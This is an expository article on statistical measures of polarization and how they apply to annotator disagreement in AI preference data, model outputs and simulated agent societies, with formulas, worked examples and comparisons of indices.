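# Polarization measures applied to disagreement among people and AI systems

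## What polarization measures are and what AI preference data look like

Polarization measures are indices of how divided a population is, calculated from its members' opinions or the ties among them. Political scientists, sociologists and economists built most of them for surveys, votes and incomes. Researchers now apply the same indices to people who judge the outputs of AI systems, to the systems' own answers, and to simulated societies of AI agents. Whether an index still means the same thing in these settings depends on which property of a population it measures and on the form of the data.

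### The senses of "polarization"

*Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes nine properties that the word "polarization" covers, all describing how people are distributed along a single scale of opinion. Four of them do not involve groups. Spread is the distance between the two most extreme people, and dispersion is how far people lie from the average. Coverage is the share of positions on the scale that at least one person holds. Regionalization is the number of empty stretches on the scale.

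The other five apply only after someone has sorted the population into groups:

- community fragmentation, the number of groups;
- distinctness, how few people sit between the groups or in their overlap;
- group divergence, the distance between the groups' averages;
- group consensus, how closely members of the same group agree;
- size parity, how equal the groups are in size.

Researchers can define groups from the data, counting each peak in a histogram as one group, or by an outside attribute such as party or country. The two methods can give different groups. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) show in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the physics of opinion change, that two parties with different average opinions can combine to form a single peak.

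A small example shows that these properties don't always change together. Ten people rate an AI system's answer from 1 to 7. Five give it a 3 and five give it a 5, so there are two camps with nobody between them. The spread, measured as the range, is two points, and the dispersion, measured as the average distance from the mean, is one point. If the ratings are instead 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, the spread rises to six points and the dispersion to 1.4, but the ratings form a single broad group centered on 4. If nine people give a 1 and one person gives a 7, the gap between the two groups is three times as large as in the first case, but one group is a single person and the dispersion is 1.08, almost the same as in the first case.

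Bramson and colleagues argue that for any two of the nine senses, one can construct a case like this, in which one rises while the other stays the same or falls. Two authors can therefore look at the same data and report opposite trends in "bimodality", the two-peaked shape that political scientists most often have in mind, because the peaks may be moving apart while the space between them fills up. Burattini Freire, Cha and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the nine senses as complementary diagnostics in *SimPol*, a simulation study of 23 European countries.

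The same thing happens in real surveys. Between 1972 and 2008, an American election survey asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale about women's role in public life, where 1 meant equal roles. The average answer fell from 3.92 to 1.98. The answers first formed three sizeable groups but later concentrated at 1, and size parity fell from 0.96 to 0.67. Dispersion also fell, but many of the other measures hardly changed.

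Researchers disagree about whether higher values of some measures mean more or less polarization. In the 2016 paper, greater coverage means more polarization because more distinct views are present. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) reverses this, treating a society as polarized when its views are concentrated in narrow bands and the rest of the scale is empty. *Measures of Polarization and Diversity*, an earlier paper by the same group, applies one set of measures to both concepts. Higher values of most of these measures, including dispersion, mean more of both, but close agreement within groups raises polarization and lowers diversity. A developer who wants diverse annotators but fears polarized ones may therefore be using the same number to measure both.

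According to Starnini and colleagues, most researchers consider polarization highest when people split into two equal groups, each unanimous, at opposite ends of the scale, and lowest when everyone holds the same position, whatever it is. There is no standard way to rank the distributions in between. Extremeness, the distance of opinions from neutral, needs separate treatment because everyone can agree completely on a position as far from neutral as the scale allows.

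In the narrow sense, polarization is the division of a population into groups that are internally similar and far apart from each other. This is close to a definition that the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed in 1994. It differs from dispersion, because opinions can be spread out without forming camps. It also differs from segregation, which is the extent to which people or agents interact only with those who share their opinion. Bramson and colleagues exclude segregation from their list because it describes who interacts with whom, not how beliefs are distributed. *netseg* (2026), a paper on a software package for measuring both polarization and segregation, notes that the literature sometimes conflates them. Dispersion and segregation can also move in opposite directions. In Bin Tareaf's simulations (*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, 2026), societies of AI agents with more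 varied personalities had more dispersed opinions and less segregation.

### How preference data come about

The standard method for using human judgments to steer what language models write is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preference data, records of which of two or more outputs people preferred, and use them to train a reward model that predicts how much people will like an output. Third, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward higher-scoring answers. A penalty usually keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

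The people who rate or compare outputs are annotators, and each comment, answer or pair of answers they judge is an item. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The record consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

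Few people would disagree with that choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes an item that would divide people. A user writes about struggling with a loss, and one reply draws on the user's faith while the other offers secular comfort. Some users want the first and some the second, and neither group is making a mistake that more careful annotation would fix.

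The reward model turns such choices into one score per answer. In the usual statistical model, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues explain. Annotators split evenly between two answers whether they all like both equally or all dislike both equally.

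Lambert writes that professional workforces supply the data for the most popular models. A smaller example Lambert gives is a contract of about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks. AI models now also do some of the judging. Lambert's open questions include whether to treat disagreement among annotators as noise or as a signal.

Measuring that disagreement requires several people to judge the same item, and in many datasets they don't. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed comparisons with at least two independent judgments and found that many open datasets did not qualify. Some had varied annotators but failed because each annotator had rated a different subset of responses. One dataset it used had two crowdworkers and two experts judge every pair, and another had three to five annotators per item.

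A dataset release may omit individual judgments even when several people judged each item. HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset, at first contained only the mean score of five annotators, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports; a later update added the individual annotations. A mean in the middle of a five-point scale could come from five people who all chose the middle, or from two at each end and one in the middle. No index can distinguish these cases using only the mean. Aggregation, which turns many people's judgments into one label, score or decision, loses this information when it happens before anyone measures division. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built, has more overlap between annotators than most. It contains 233,319 comparisons from five countries, with at least ten annotators on more than 2,500 sets of responses.

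### Five forms of data

For **ratings on a scale**, an annotator gives an item a number, for instance for helpfulness. The points have an order, and most polarization indices also treat the steps between them as equal. Almost every sense of polarization applies to these ratings in principle, but Bramson and colleagues set aside spread, coverage and regionalization for surveys with short scales, because nearly every point is chosen by at least one respondent.

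In a two-way choice, an annotator picks the better of two answers. Interfaces often record the strength of the preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers then usually reduce it to a binary signal, as Lambert notes. This leaves a single share for each item, such as 70 percent for the first answer. Any disagreement puts votes in both categories, so checking for two peaks adds no information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* favours recording ties because annotators sometimes have no preference, but the resulting middle category would make consensus ambiguous. Starnini and colleagues compare a population split 85 to 15 with nobody neutral against one with 80 percent neutral and 10 percent on each side. The first has a larger majority and the second has smaller differences of opinion, so either could count as closer to consensus.

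In a **ranking**, an annotator puts several outputs in order. Picking one favourite out of four, as in Community Alignment, gives a ranking with only first place filled in. Rankings do not lie along a line, so "the average ranking" has no obvious meaning. One can still count how many pairs of outputs two annotators place in opposite order, then average that count over all pairs of annotators. This kind of index needs only a distance between any two opinions, so it would also work for texts.

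**Repeated answers sampled from a model.** Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Zhang and colleagues ran 60 everyday prompts through 21 models, 20 times each, and asked 15,000 people in five countries which responses they preferred. The models' answers varied far less than the people's preferences. Those preferences had a single peak around the balanced position, but they were dispersed, with many people well away from it.

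**Networks of interacting agents.** A language-model agent is a language model given a role, a memory and the ability to act or talk with others. Bin Tareaf's agents each have a name, an age, an occupation and a personality profile; they read a feed, post, follow one another and hold opinions from −3 to +3. Such a simulation records both the agents' opinions and who follows whom. Network measures differ from one another as much as opinion measures do. *Whose Polarization Is It?* (2026) compares seven network measures by how far they capture extreme opinions, the clustering of like with like, and the separation between opposing groups.

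The table below shows which indices can be computed from each form of data. Fractionalization is the probability that two randomly drawn members belong to different groups. Entropy is a related measure of how evenly people are distributed across categories.

| Form of data | Indices it admits | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on a scale | Dispersion, tests for two peaks, indices of group distance and size | Steps on the scale must be comparable |
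| Two-way choices | Size of the minority, fractionalization, entropy | One share per item, so no shape to measure |
| Rankings | Average distance between rankings; fractionalization of first choices | No natural midpoint or average |
| Repeated model answers | Fractionalization and entropy after sorting into categories; rating indices if the answers are numbers | Draws from one model are not separate people |
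| Networks of agents | Segregation and clustering of ties; rating indices for the opinions | Ties and opinions need separate measures |

### Three questions for any index

Polarization measures differ in what they assume about the data. Most of the example measures in Bramson and colleagues require ordered values with meaningful distances between them, and they leave out replies such as "don't know". Coverage also works for unordered categories. Indices of group distance require groups, and the result can depend on how a researcher identifies them.

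Measuring polarization requires deciding what counts as one member of the population. Political scientists already face this problem, since a country's politicians can be deeply divided while its voters are not. AI data adds more options, because a member could be a person, a single judgment by that person, a model, one sampled answer, or one simulated agent. In PersonalLLM, one of the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, the "annotators" are reward models with different training. A hundred agents that all run on one language model could be counted as a hundred members or as one.

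If five annotators choose between two answers by tossing coins, they split three to two, the most even division possible, in 62.5 percent of cases and are unanimous in about 6 percent. A dataset full of three-to-two splits is therefore weak evidence of real camps. A null model, which is a randomized version of the data, addresses this by showing what score chance alone would give. *netseg* suggests using such models to compare network measures.

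Counts of peaks also need to be checked against sampling error. In the 1996 American General Social Survey, the share of people calling themselves "conservative" rose to 18.4 percent, passing the 16.7 percent who called themselves "slightly conservative". Under Bramson and colleagues' rule, this 1.7-point gap created a new group. With 2,000 respondents, the standard error of such a gap is about 1.3 points. The peak lasted until 2010, so it was probably real, but the 1996 data alone could not have shown that.

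## Formal tests of measures on a rating scale

Suppose 100 annotators rate one AI answer from 1 to 5. Four possible results are enough to separate most of the indices in common use:

- A: 50 annotators give a 1 and 50 give a 5.
- B: 20 annotators choose each of the five points.
- C: 70 annotators choose 1, and 15, 8, 4 and 3 choose the points from 2 to 5. This is a single peak with a thin tail.
- D: 90 annotators give a 1 and 10 give a 5.

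Only A and D consist of two separate groups, and only A's groups are equal in size. In the formulas below, pᵢ is the share of annotators who choose point i, and xᵢ is the value of that point.

### Six formulas

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, μ:

Variance = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − μ)²

Variance measures dispersion. In A, the mean rating is 3 and every annotator's rating is two points from it, so the variance is 4, the highest possible on a five-point scale.

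Sarle's bimodality coefficient combines two other properties of a distribution. Skewness, γ, measures how lopsided it is. Kurtosis, κ, is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance, and it is large when a few people lie far out. The coefficient is

Sarle = (γ² + 1) / κ

Kurtosis is never smaller than γ² + 1, and the two are equal only when people use exactly two points of the scale. The coefficient therefore has a maximum of 1. A flat distribution over a continuous range has a kurtosis of 9/5, which gives 5/9, and researchers read anything above that as two-peaked. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, trace the coefficient to the 1990 manual of the statistics program SAS, which gives a version for samples of n people:

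Corrected Sarle = (g² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

Here g is the sample's skewness and k is its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), both adjusted for sample size. As the sample grows, the added term approaches 3, so the two versions converge.

The Esteban-Ray index starts from individuals. Each person feels some antagonism toward each person in another group, and the antagonism grows with the distance between them and with the size of the first person's own group. Adding this up over all pairs gives, apart from a scaling constant,

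Esteban-Ray = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ¹⁺ᵅ pⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The exponent α sets how much extra weight larger groups get. At α = 0 they get none. Esteban and Ray allow values up to about 1.6, and many applied papers use 1. On a rating scale, a group is everyone who chose the same point. With α = 1, each half of distribution A contributes 0.5² × 0.5 × 4 = 0.5, so the total is 1, the maximum.

Van der Eijk's agreement index divides a histogram into horizontal layers. The first layer is as high as the lowest non-empty bar and covers every occupied point. Removing it empties at least one point, and the procedure then repeats with what is left. Each layer is just a pattern of occupied and empty points, with the score

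Layer agreement = U × (1 − (S − 1) / (K − 1))

where S is the number of occupied points and K the number of points on the scale. U is 1 if the layer has no gaps. Otherwise it depends on sets of three points in order: T₁ counts those in which two occupied points have an empty one beside them, and T₂ those in which two occupied points have an empty one between them.

U = ((K − 2)T₁ − (K − 1)T₂) / ((K − 2)(T₁ + T₂))

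The index is the average over layers, weighted by the number of people in each. It is 1 when everyone chooses the same point, 0 for a flat histogram and −1 when half the people are at each end. In D, the lowest layer contains ten people at each end and scores −1, and the other 80 people, all at point 1, score 1. The average is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. Programmers can check their code against Ruedin's *agreement*, the manual page of a software package, where counts of 30, 40, 210, 130, 530, 50 and 10 give 0.611. Survey researchers often use the index; *What polarizes citizens?*, for example, applies it to 817 survey items from Germany. Subtracting the index from 1 and halving the result gives a polarization score from 0 to 1.

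The nDFU, or normalized distance from unimodality, looks for a second peak. Starting from the tallest bar, one moves outward in both directions. In a one-peaked histogram the bars never rise along the way. If they do rise, the index is the largest single rise divided by the height of the tallest bar, pₘ:

nDFU = max (pᵢ − share at the next point toward the main peak) / pₘ

Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024) introduced this normalized version in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*. The paper gives flat distributions as an example of the maximum score of 1, although its formula gives them 0. The printed algorithm also skips the first point of the scale when the main peak lies to its right, so the mirror image of D would score 0 while D scores 0.11. The formula in *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) avoids this second problem by including every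 point.

The Wasserstein bipolarization index measures how close a distribution is to A. Lee and Sobel (2024), in *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index*, imagine moving people along the scale until half are at each end, by the cheapest route. After rescaling the scale to run from 0 to 1, the index is

Iₚ = 1 − 2^(1/p) × Wₚ

Wₚ is the p-th root of the average of everyone's moves, each raised to the power p. With p = 1 a move counts in proportion to its length, and with p = 2 long moves count for more. In C, 50 of the 70 people at point 1 can stay there. The other 20 must cross the whole scale, the 15 at point 2 must cross three quarters of it, and so on. The average move is 0.3625 of the scale's length, so I₁ is 1 − 2 × 0.3625, or 0.275.

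### The four distributions

| Index | A (50, 0, 0, 0, 50) | B (20 each) | C (70, 15, 8, 4, 3) | D (90, 0, 0, 0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.44 |
| Sarle, uncorrected | 1 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Esteban-Ray, α = 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Van der Eijk, as polarization | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| nDFU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Wasserstein, p = 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
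| Wasserstein, p = 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

All six indices give A their highest value, but they agree on little else.

Sarle's coefficient is above 5/9 for all four distributions, including B and C, which have no second peak. B exceeds 5/9 because the scale is short. A flat distribution over five points has a kurtosis of 1.7, slightly below the 1.8 of a continuous one, which raises the coefficient to 0.59. The coefficient would be 0.67 over three points and 0.57 over seven, so a flat result on any rating scale counts as two-peaked. C exceeds 5/9 because of its tail. Its skewness is 1.94, and the square of this raises the numerator to 4.76, while the denominator, the kurtosis, is 6.02.

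D scores 1 for a different reason: its annotators use only two points. Any such distribution scores 1, whatever the sizes of the groups and the distance between them. The coefficient would be 1 even if 90 annotators gave a 4 and ten gave a 5, which most people would call near-agreement. The uncorrected coefficient is also 1 for every two-way choice on which annotators disagree at all.

The Esteban-Ray scores for B, C and D lie within 0.05 of one another, although their shapes differ greatly. B has five groups, each too small to contribute much. In C, one group is large but most of the others are close to it. In D, the groups are as far apart as possible, but one is small. The majority's antagonism toward the minority contributes 0.324 of D's score of 0.36, and the minority's antagonism toward the majority contributes the other 0.036. The majority contributes more because it has more members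 and because the formula gives each member of a larger group more weight.

Variance is higher in D than in C, but the Wasserstein index is lower because it depends on the distance to A. To turn D into A, 40 people must cross the whole scale, while in C only 20 must do so and many others are already partway. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, prove that for p = 1 the distance to A and the average distance from the median always add up to the same constant. I₁ is therefore twice the average distance from the median, measured on the 0-to-1 scale, which gives 2 × 0.1375 = 0.275 in C and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 in D. This means the p = 1 version is simply a measure of dispersion, even though it was derived from the idea of two opposing camps.

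The nDFU is the only index that is 0 for both one-peaked shapes, but it does not measure how far apart the ratings are. If the half of A at 5 moved to 3, the nDFU would still be 1, while the variance would fall from 4 to 1.

### Axioms, and which indices break them

Lee and Sobel derive their index from five requirements. They state them for the distance to the fully separated distribution, where a smaller distance means more polarization. In words:

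1. Identical distributions get identical scores.
2. Shifting the scale changes nothing, and stretching it multiplies the distance by the same factor.
3. When people on one side of the center move outward, polarization does not fall.
4. When people on one side of the center move closer together and their average stays the same, polarization does not fall.
5. The measure is a true mathematical distance between distributions.

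Variance violates the fourth axiom, since bringing people together always lowers it. Lee and Sobel find that Sarle's coefficient violates the first axiom, because the corrected version gives different values to samples of different sizes with the same shape, and the third, because moving two equal camps apart leaves it unchanged. Taken literally, the third axiom allows the value to stay the same, but a small example shows that the coefficient can also fall.

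The example starts with 50 people at 2 and 50 at 4, then moves ten people from 2 to 1. A second example, which tests the fourth axiom, starts with 25 people at 1, 25 at 3 and 50 at 5, then moves the first two groups to 2.

| Index | Ten people move outward | Two groups merge |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 → 1.29 | 2.75 → 2.25 |
| Sarle, uncorrected | 1 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 1 |
| Esteban-Ray, α = 1 | 0.50 → 0.47 | 0.63 → 0.75 |
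| Van der Eijk, as polarization | 0.42 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.71 |
| nDFU | 1 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 1 |
| Wasserstein, p = 1 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| Wasserstein, p = 2 | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.75 |

Four of the six indices fall when people move outward, which breaks the third axiom. Only the Wasserstein index passes both tests, and with p = 1 it passes the second test only because the axiom allows ties. Passing a test on one example doesn't prove that an index satisfies an axiom, although failing does prove that it breaks one. For instance, if only ten people from each of the two groups moved to point 2, the Esteban-Ray index would fall from 0.63 to 0.54 and the nDFU from 0.5 to 0.3, so both also break the fourth axiom.

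Whether an index should satisfy the third axiom is debatable. The ten people who move from 2 to 1 are now further from their opponents, but they have also shrunk a united camp of 50. Both effects count in Esteban and Ray's theory. Aranda and colleagues find the same pattern in their own index, which measures the effort needed to bring everyone to one position. They start with 40 people at 0.25 and 60 at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and move some of the 60 to the extreme. When the index is set to give extra weight to large groups and long distances, it falls if about 17 people or fewer move and rises if more do. There is good reason to keep the third axiom when measuring how badly an average rating represents the annotators, but someone looking for cohesive camps may prefer to drop it.

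The Wasserstein index also depends on the choice of center. Lee and Sobel use the median, which always puts half the people on each side, but mention the neutral point of the scale as an alternative. With the center at 3, the fully separated version of D is D itself, so its score would rise from 0.20 to 1. A unanimous rating of 1 would also score 1. The power p matters less but can change a ranking. Lee and Sobel applied the index to a survey question on compulsory COVID-19 vaccination in 11 countries, with answers from 0 to 100. The United States and the United Kingdom were the most polarized with both p = 1 and p = 2, but France was more polarized than China with p = 1 and less polarized with p = 2.

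Esteban and Ray proposed their own axioms for populations with three groups. Polarization must rise when two small groups merge, if they are close together and far from the large third group. It must rise when the middle group moves toward the smaller outer group, if it was already closer to that one. It must also rise when equal numbers of the middle group's members move to each end. Multiplying the size of every group in two populations by the same number must not change which population is more polarized.

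Esteban and Ray concluded that only their formula satisfies these conditions, with α as its one free parameter. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, show that this result depends on treating people as infinitely divisible. When the smallest possible group is one person, as with annotators, many more formulas qualify. The distance |xᵢ − xⱼ| can be replaced by its square, or by any other function that starts at zero and grows at least in proportion to distance. The axiom about merging then amounts to requiring that α be above 0. The axiom about the middle group's move amounts to requiring that each extra unit of distance have at least as much effect as the one before. All the axioms hold for any such function if α is no higher than about 1.6.

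Crespo and Raventós-Pujol give a practical reason for using the larger family. In their example, a population has groups at both ends and in the middle, and the middle group splits and moves very close to the two ends. By Esteban and Ray's own reasoning, polarization should rise when the middle empties. Yet the standard index falls whenever α is 0.3 or more, because it counts the people who moved as separate small groups and not as part of the groups beside them. With squared distances, the index rises for every permitted α. Aranda and colleagues report a related failure in a population with half its members at the midpoint and a quarter at each end. When a tenth of the population moves slightly from the midpoint toward each end, the index with α = 0.8 falls from 0.53 to 0.44.

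These failures matter for rating scales because the number of points determines who counts as a group. With α = 1, two camps score 0.44 if their members are divided evenly between 1 and 2 on one side and between 4 and 5 on the other. Two camps united at 2 and 4 score 0.50, although they are closer together on average. People can differ slightly from their own side in more ways on a finer scale, so Esteban-Ray scores from a five-point and a ten-point scale are not comparable. Squaring the distances also helps with the four distributions above. B and C fall to 0.20 and 0.18 while D stays at 0.36, so the index now separates the two-group case from the other two.

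### When each item has three to five annotators

The examples so far assume 100 annotators. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos note that many datasets for language research have only three to five per comment, and preference datasets often have similarly few. Some of the indices stop working with so few annotators.

The corrected version of Sarle's coefficient divides by n − 3, so it is undefined for three annotators. With four, the added term in the denominator is 3 × 9 / 2 = 13.5, which outweighs the other terms. If two annotators choose one end of the scale and two choose the other, they are as divided as possible, but the coefficient is about 0.09 in the form that Lee and Sobel print and 0.13 with the fuller adjustment that Pfister and colleagues describe. Both values are far below the 5/9 threshold. An even split first passes the threshold at ten annotators with the fuller adjustment and at 14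 in Lee and Sobel's form.

The coefficient also ranks splits in small groups in the wrong order, giving a higher score when one annotator dissents than when the group divides more evenly. With the fuller adjustment, a three-to-one split among four annotators scores 0.29, more than twice the score of a two-to-two split. Among five annotators, a four-to-one split scores 0.46 and a three-to-two split scores 0.29.

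Leaving out the correction doesn't help. The uncorrected coefficient is 1 whenever the ratings use only two points of the scale, so three annotators' ratings of 4, 4 and 5 score the same as ratings of 1, 1 and 5. Pfister and colleagues also point out that the coefficient has no known probability distribution, so there is no proper test of whether a score is higher than chance would produce. They suggest using the coefficient together with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a sample departs from the closest one-peaked distribution and provides a p-value.

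The nDFU has a different problem with small groups. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos treat it as undefined for two annotators and barely useful for three. With two annotators, the formula would give 0 if their ratings were equal or adjacent and 1 otherwise. With five, it can take more values, but chance alone often produces a second peak. If five annotators picked points on a five-point scale at random, 65 percent of items would have an nDFU above 0 and 12 percent would reach the maximum of 1. Pavlopoulos and Likas call 0 the natural threshold for treating an item as polarized, although they allow others. Their three datasets average between 5.6 and 8.4 annotations per text, so noise could account for many of the texts above that threshold.

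Pavlopoulos and Likas argue that the nDFU works even with ten or fewer annotations, because its correlation with expert judgments stays high when they average the judgments of only a few experts. But the experts were judging histograms of about 100 opinions each. The experiment varied the number of experts but not the number of opinions per histogram, so it does not show how the index behaves when an item has five ratings.

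### Comparisons on synthetic and real distributions

*Quantifying Polarization* (Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested five measures on six artificial distributions, each with 10,000 values between −1 and +1. The measures were Sarle's coefficient, the dip test, van der Eijk's index, the unnormalized distance from unimodality, and "balance", the size of the smaller side divided by that of the larger. One distribution was a bell curve and one fell steadily from a peak at the left. The other four mixed two bell curves, in equal or unequal proportions and with centers closer together or further apart.

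Every measure classified the single bell curve correctly and gave the same score to a distribution and its mirror image. Sarle's coefficient classified the steadily falling distribution as strongly bimodal, the same error as in C. Van der Eijk's index did not detect the two visible peaks in one distribution but detected them in a similar one whose peaks were further apart, because the index depends on the distance between peaks. For example, if half the annotators choose 1 and half choose 3 on a five-point scale, the index converts to a polarization score of 0.42, below the 0.50 of a flat distribution. The distance from unimodality does not depend on how far apart the peaks are. Di Martino and colleagues regard sensitivity to the distance between peaks as an advantage or a drawback depending on whether one's definition of polarization includes separation.

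The artificial data also have a weakness. According to the paper, each bell curve in the mixtures has a standard deviation of 1, and their centers are at most 1.5 apart. Two such curves in equal proportions merge into a single hump. Unless the printed standard deviation is a mistake, any second peak must therefore come from cutting the values off at −1 and +1. This problem does not affect the result for the steadily falling distribution.

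Di Martino and colleagues then applied the measures to 117,457 comment sections under political videos on YouTube. They estimated each user's leaning from the channels the user commented on, and looked at the mix of leanings in each section. Sarle's coefficient was above 0.55 in 78 percent of the sections. The dip test found a significant departure from one peak in 3 percent, and van der Eijk's polarization score was above 0.5 in 1 percent. The correct figure is unknown, but most sections leaned heavily to one side, and Sarle's coefficient fails on distributions of that kind. A separate method that counts peaks found a single peak in 87 percent of the sections large enough to analyze. A researcher who used Sarle's coefficient alone would have reported that most political discussions on YouTube bring two camps together, while the other measures suggest that most do not.

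Aranda and colleagues calculated several indices for every possible distribution of 100 people over five positions, rather than for selected examples. There are 4,598,126 such distributions, or 2,299,726 if mirror images count once. They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two indices order every pair of distributions the same way and −1 when they always disagree. Variance and a dispersion index based on information theory correlated at 0.92. The Esteban-Ray index with α at its upper limit of 1.6 correlated with most others at less than 0.4, so at that setting it measures something quite different from dispersion.

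Using the complete list avoids the risk of choosing convenient examples, but it gives every distribution equal weight, and in real ratings some distributions are more common than others. Only 5 percent of the distributions on the list put 70 or more people on one position, as C and D do. If most items in a dataset look like C, the correlations among indices could be very different from those across the list.

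Aranda and colleagues also compared the indices with human judgments, because two indices can correlate highly and both be wrong. The judgments came from *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments* (Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima, 2021). Koudenburg and colleagues invited 294 researchers who had published on polarization, and 60 took part. Each researcher looked at 15 histograms of opinions on a five-point scale and scored each histogram from 0 (not polarized) to 100 (completely polarized).

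| Index | Kendall correlation with the experts' ranking |
|---|---|
| Minimal Effort to Consensus, best setting | 0.89 |
| Esteban-Ray, α = 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Average distance from the median (equivalent to Wasserstein, p = 1) | 0.77 |
| Van der Eijk | 0.67 |
| Esteban-Ray, α = 1.6 | 0.52 |

The 15 histograms form only 105 pairs. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.89 means that an index orders about six pairs differently from the experts, and 0.77 means about twelve. Aranda and colleagues also chose the setting for their own index by searching for the best match to these same histograms, so its 0.89 is optimistic. The gap between the two Esteban-Ray rows is large enough to take more seriously, and it suggests that setting α at the top of the permitted range will often produce results that contradict expert judgment. Pavlopoulos and Likas report a correlation of 0.90 for the nDFU on the same 15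 histograms, but they used Pearson's correlation, which compares scores instead of ranks, so their figure is not directly comparable with the others.

Koudenburg and colleagues had compared some of these indices with the experts' judgments by typical error, measured in points on the 100-point scale, and reached a different order. The error was 11.4 for van der Eijk's index, 14.3 for Esteban-Ray with α = 1, 14.8 with α = 0.8, and 27.9 for the standard deviation. Van der Eijk's index does better than Esteban-Ray here but worse in the ranking test, because the Esteban-Ray index has no fixed scale. The software they used produced values from 61 to 190 with α = 0 and from 11 to 29 with α = 1.6, and this mismatch with the 100-point scale counts as error even when the order is right. The ranking test is more relevant for comparing items with one another, but the size of the error matters for a fixed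 cutoff, such as setting aside every item above 50.

The experts' agreement about the extremes is not independent evidence, because Koudenburg and colleagues first showed them worked examples that gave unanimous opinion a score of 0 and distribution A a score of 100. A plotting error also cut off some bars, and one bar meant to show 80 people showed 44. The analysis used the bars as the experts saw them. When the experts explained their judgments, 77 percent mentioned clusters, 43 percent extreme positions, 39 percent distance between groups, and only 16 percent groups of similar size.

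Koudenburg and colleagues fitted a new index to the judgments. It counts only pairs of people on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint, with more weight for pairs that are further apart. Its typical error on the histograms used to fit it was 7.6 points. It gives 100 for distribution A, 46 for B, 19 for C and 36 for D, the same order as variance. It treats everyone on one side of the midpoint as agreeing, so it is 0 when opinions are divided among 3, 4 and 5. This makes sense for a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". But a helpfulness rating may have no neutral point, and then annotators who give an answer a 3 may really disagree with those who give it a 5.

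## Formal models that count camps: entropy and the chance of conflict

The indices for rating scales depend on where each opinion lies on the scale, but many disagreements have no scale. For example, annotators may pick one of four answers, or a customer and an AI system may want different things from the same purchase. Researchers can still count the members of each group and sometimes judge which groups are in conflict. Entropy, fractionalization and the misalignment score need only this information.

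### Entropy

Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to predict which category a randomly chosen person belongs to. If pᵢ is the share of people in category i,

Entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The unit of entropy is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Entropy is 0 when everyone is in one category and highest when people divide evenly among all the categories.

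Entropy depends only on the share of people at each point of a scale, so it makes no difference which points they choose. If half the annotators rate an AI answer 1 and half rate it 5, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as if half rate it 3 and half rate it 4. An even spread over all five points has 2.32 bits, more than twice as much as two camps at opposite ends. Even the one-peaked distribution from the previous section, with 70 of 100 annotators at 1 and a thin tail up to 5, has more entropy than the two camps, at 1.40 bits. Entropy therefore suits unordered categories, such as a choice among four answers, but not ratings.

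Tastle and Tastle (2006), in *Extending the Consensus Measure*, describe a repair for ordered scales that William Tastle and Mark Wierman had developed. It replaces the share inside the logarithm with a term that depends on the distance from the mean rating, μ:

Dissention = −Σ pᵢ log₂ (1 − |xᵢ − μ| / d)

Here d is the width of the scale, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. With half the annotators at each end, everyone is two points from the mean, or half the width, and the score is −log₂ 0.5 = 1. With half at 3 and half at 4, everyone is an eighth of the width from the mean, and the score is 0.19. An even spread over all five points scores 0.57. The documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, gives 0.5 for an even spread, but the formula gives a score that low only on scales of about ten points or more.

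The repaired index measures dispersion, not polarization. Two united camps at 2 and 4 score 0.42, less than an even spread. The index also ranks the previous section's four example distributions in the same order as variance. Its one link to the original formula is that dissention and entropy are equal when everyone is at one of the two ends.

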